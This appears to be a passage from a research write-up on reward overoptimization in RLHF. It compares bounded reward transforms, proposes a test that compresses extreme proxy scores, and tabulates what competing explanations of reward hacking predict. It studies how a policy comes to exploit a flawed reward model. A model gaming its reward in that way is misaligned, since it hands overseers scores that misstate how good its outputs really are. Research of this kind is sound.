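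Bounding the reward during training has given encouraging but ambiguous results. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares policies at matched KL divergence and finds that a transformed reward reduces overoptimization, especially for responses with high rewards. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), lowering the ceiling on the reward improved win rates in much the same way as raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. Both results fit every explanation, because a ceiling weakens the incentive to raise a score further, whatever is wrong with high scores. One of the 2025 paper's runs used a bounded function that rose late and then levelled off abruptly, and reward hacking appeared late in training. Because the reward was bounded, runaway scores can't explain that failure.

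A better comparison would change only the extreme scores. One arm would use the original proxy. The other would use the same proxy, but with scores above the base policy's 99.9th percentile compressed into a narrow range without changing their order. If rare, enormous scores cause the decline, the compression should prevent it. The comparison is fair only until the policy's typical score reaches the compressed range, because after that the compression acts like early stopping.

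Rounding can spoil the test because, in the 16-bit format that many reward models use, 1/(1 + e^(−U)) rounds to exactly 1 for any score above about 6.2, which creates ties and changes the best-of-n winner. Researchers should check that the winners stay the same before training. They should also transform each response's score, not the average. Kwa and colleagues argue that if an optimizer maximizes a bounded function of the average reward with a KL penalty, heavy-tailed error still leaves gold reward near the base policy's level. They add that bounding can also do harm when true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a stock-trading system.

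### Errors too rare for the pool

Even perfect results could not rule out a rarer tail. If a kind of error never appears in the pool's 1,048,576 responses, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3 divided by that number, or one in 350,000. An error that rare can change the gold reward of best-of-8,192 by at most 2.3% of its range. But at n = 350,000, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one such error, and a large enough error would then determine which response is selected.

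A larger pool only moves the limit. Fitting a light tail to the pool doesn't help either, because it requires assuming that unseen responses follow the same pattern as those in the pool.

The number of prompts is a stricter limit. If none of the 128 prompts shows a certain fault, up to 2.3% of all prompts could still have it. Training also adds risk because it can make a response far more than 8,192 times as likely. Researchers therefore need to keep collecting gold scores on the trained policy's own responses, even if the pool shows no faults.

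### What each explanation predicts

More than one explanation can be true of the same proxy, so its results may match several columns of the table. The shuffle is the best test to run first because it needs no training and directly checks whether independent error is enough.

| Test | Independent heavy-tailed error | Light-tailed error that depends on quality | Distribution shift | Too little capacity or data | Length bias |
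|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tails within bands of gold reward | The same heavy tail in every band | Light tails that differ between bands | No clear prediction for base-policy responses | Smaller errors for better proxies, with no particular tail | Errors that rise with length |
| Best-of-n with shuffled errors | Decline remains | Decline disappears or nearly so | Any decline in the base pool disappears | No clear prediction | Decline disappears, but survives shuffling within length bands |
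| Best-of-n within length bands | Decline remains | Decline remains, unless the dependence comes from length | Decline remains, unless only long answers are unfamiliar | Decline remains | Decline shrinks or disappears |
| Trained policy against base responses with equal proxy scores | Equal gold reward | Equal gold reward | Trained policy is worse | No clear prediction | Trained policy is worse only if its answers outgrow those in the pool |
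| Reward-model size crossed with new labels | Labels on high-scoring base responses work about as well as labels on policy responses | Same as for heavy-tailed error | Labels on policy responses work best | A larger proxy or random base labels are enough | New labels help only if the labeller doesn't share the bias |
| Bounded transform in training | Large improvement if the scores themselves are extreme | Little change at equal KL | Little change, unless unfamiliar responses get extreme scores | Little change at equal KL | Little change at equal KL |
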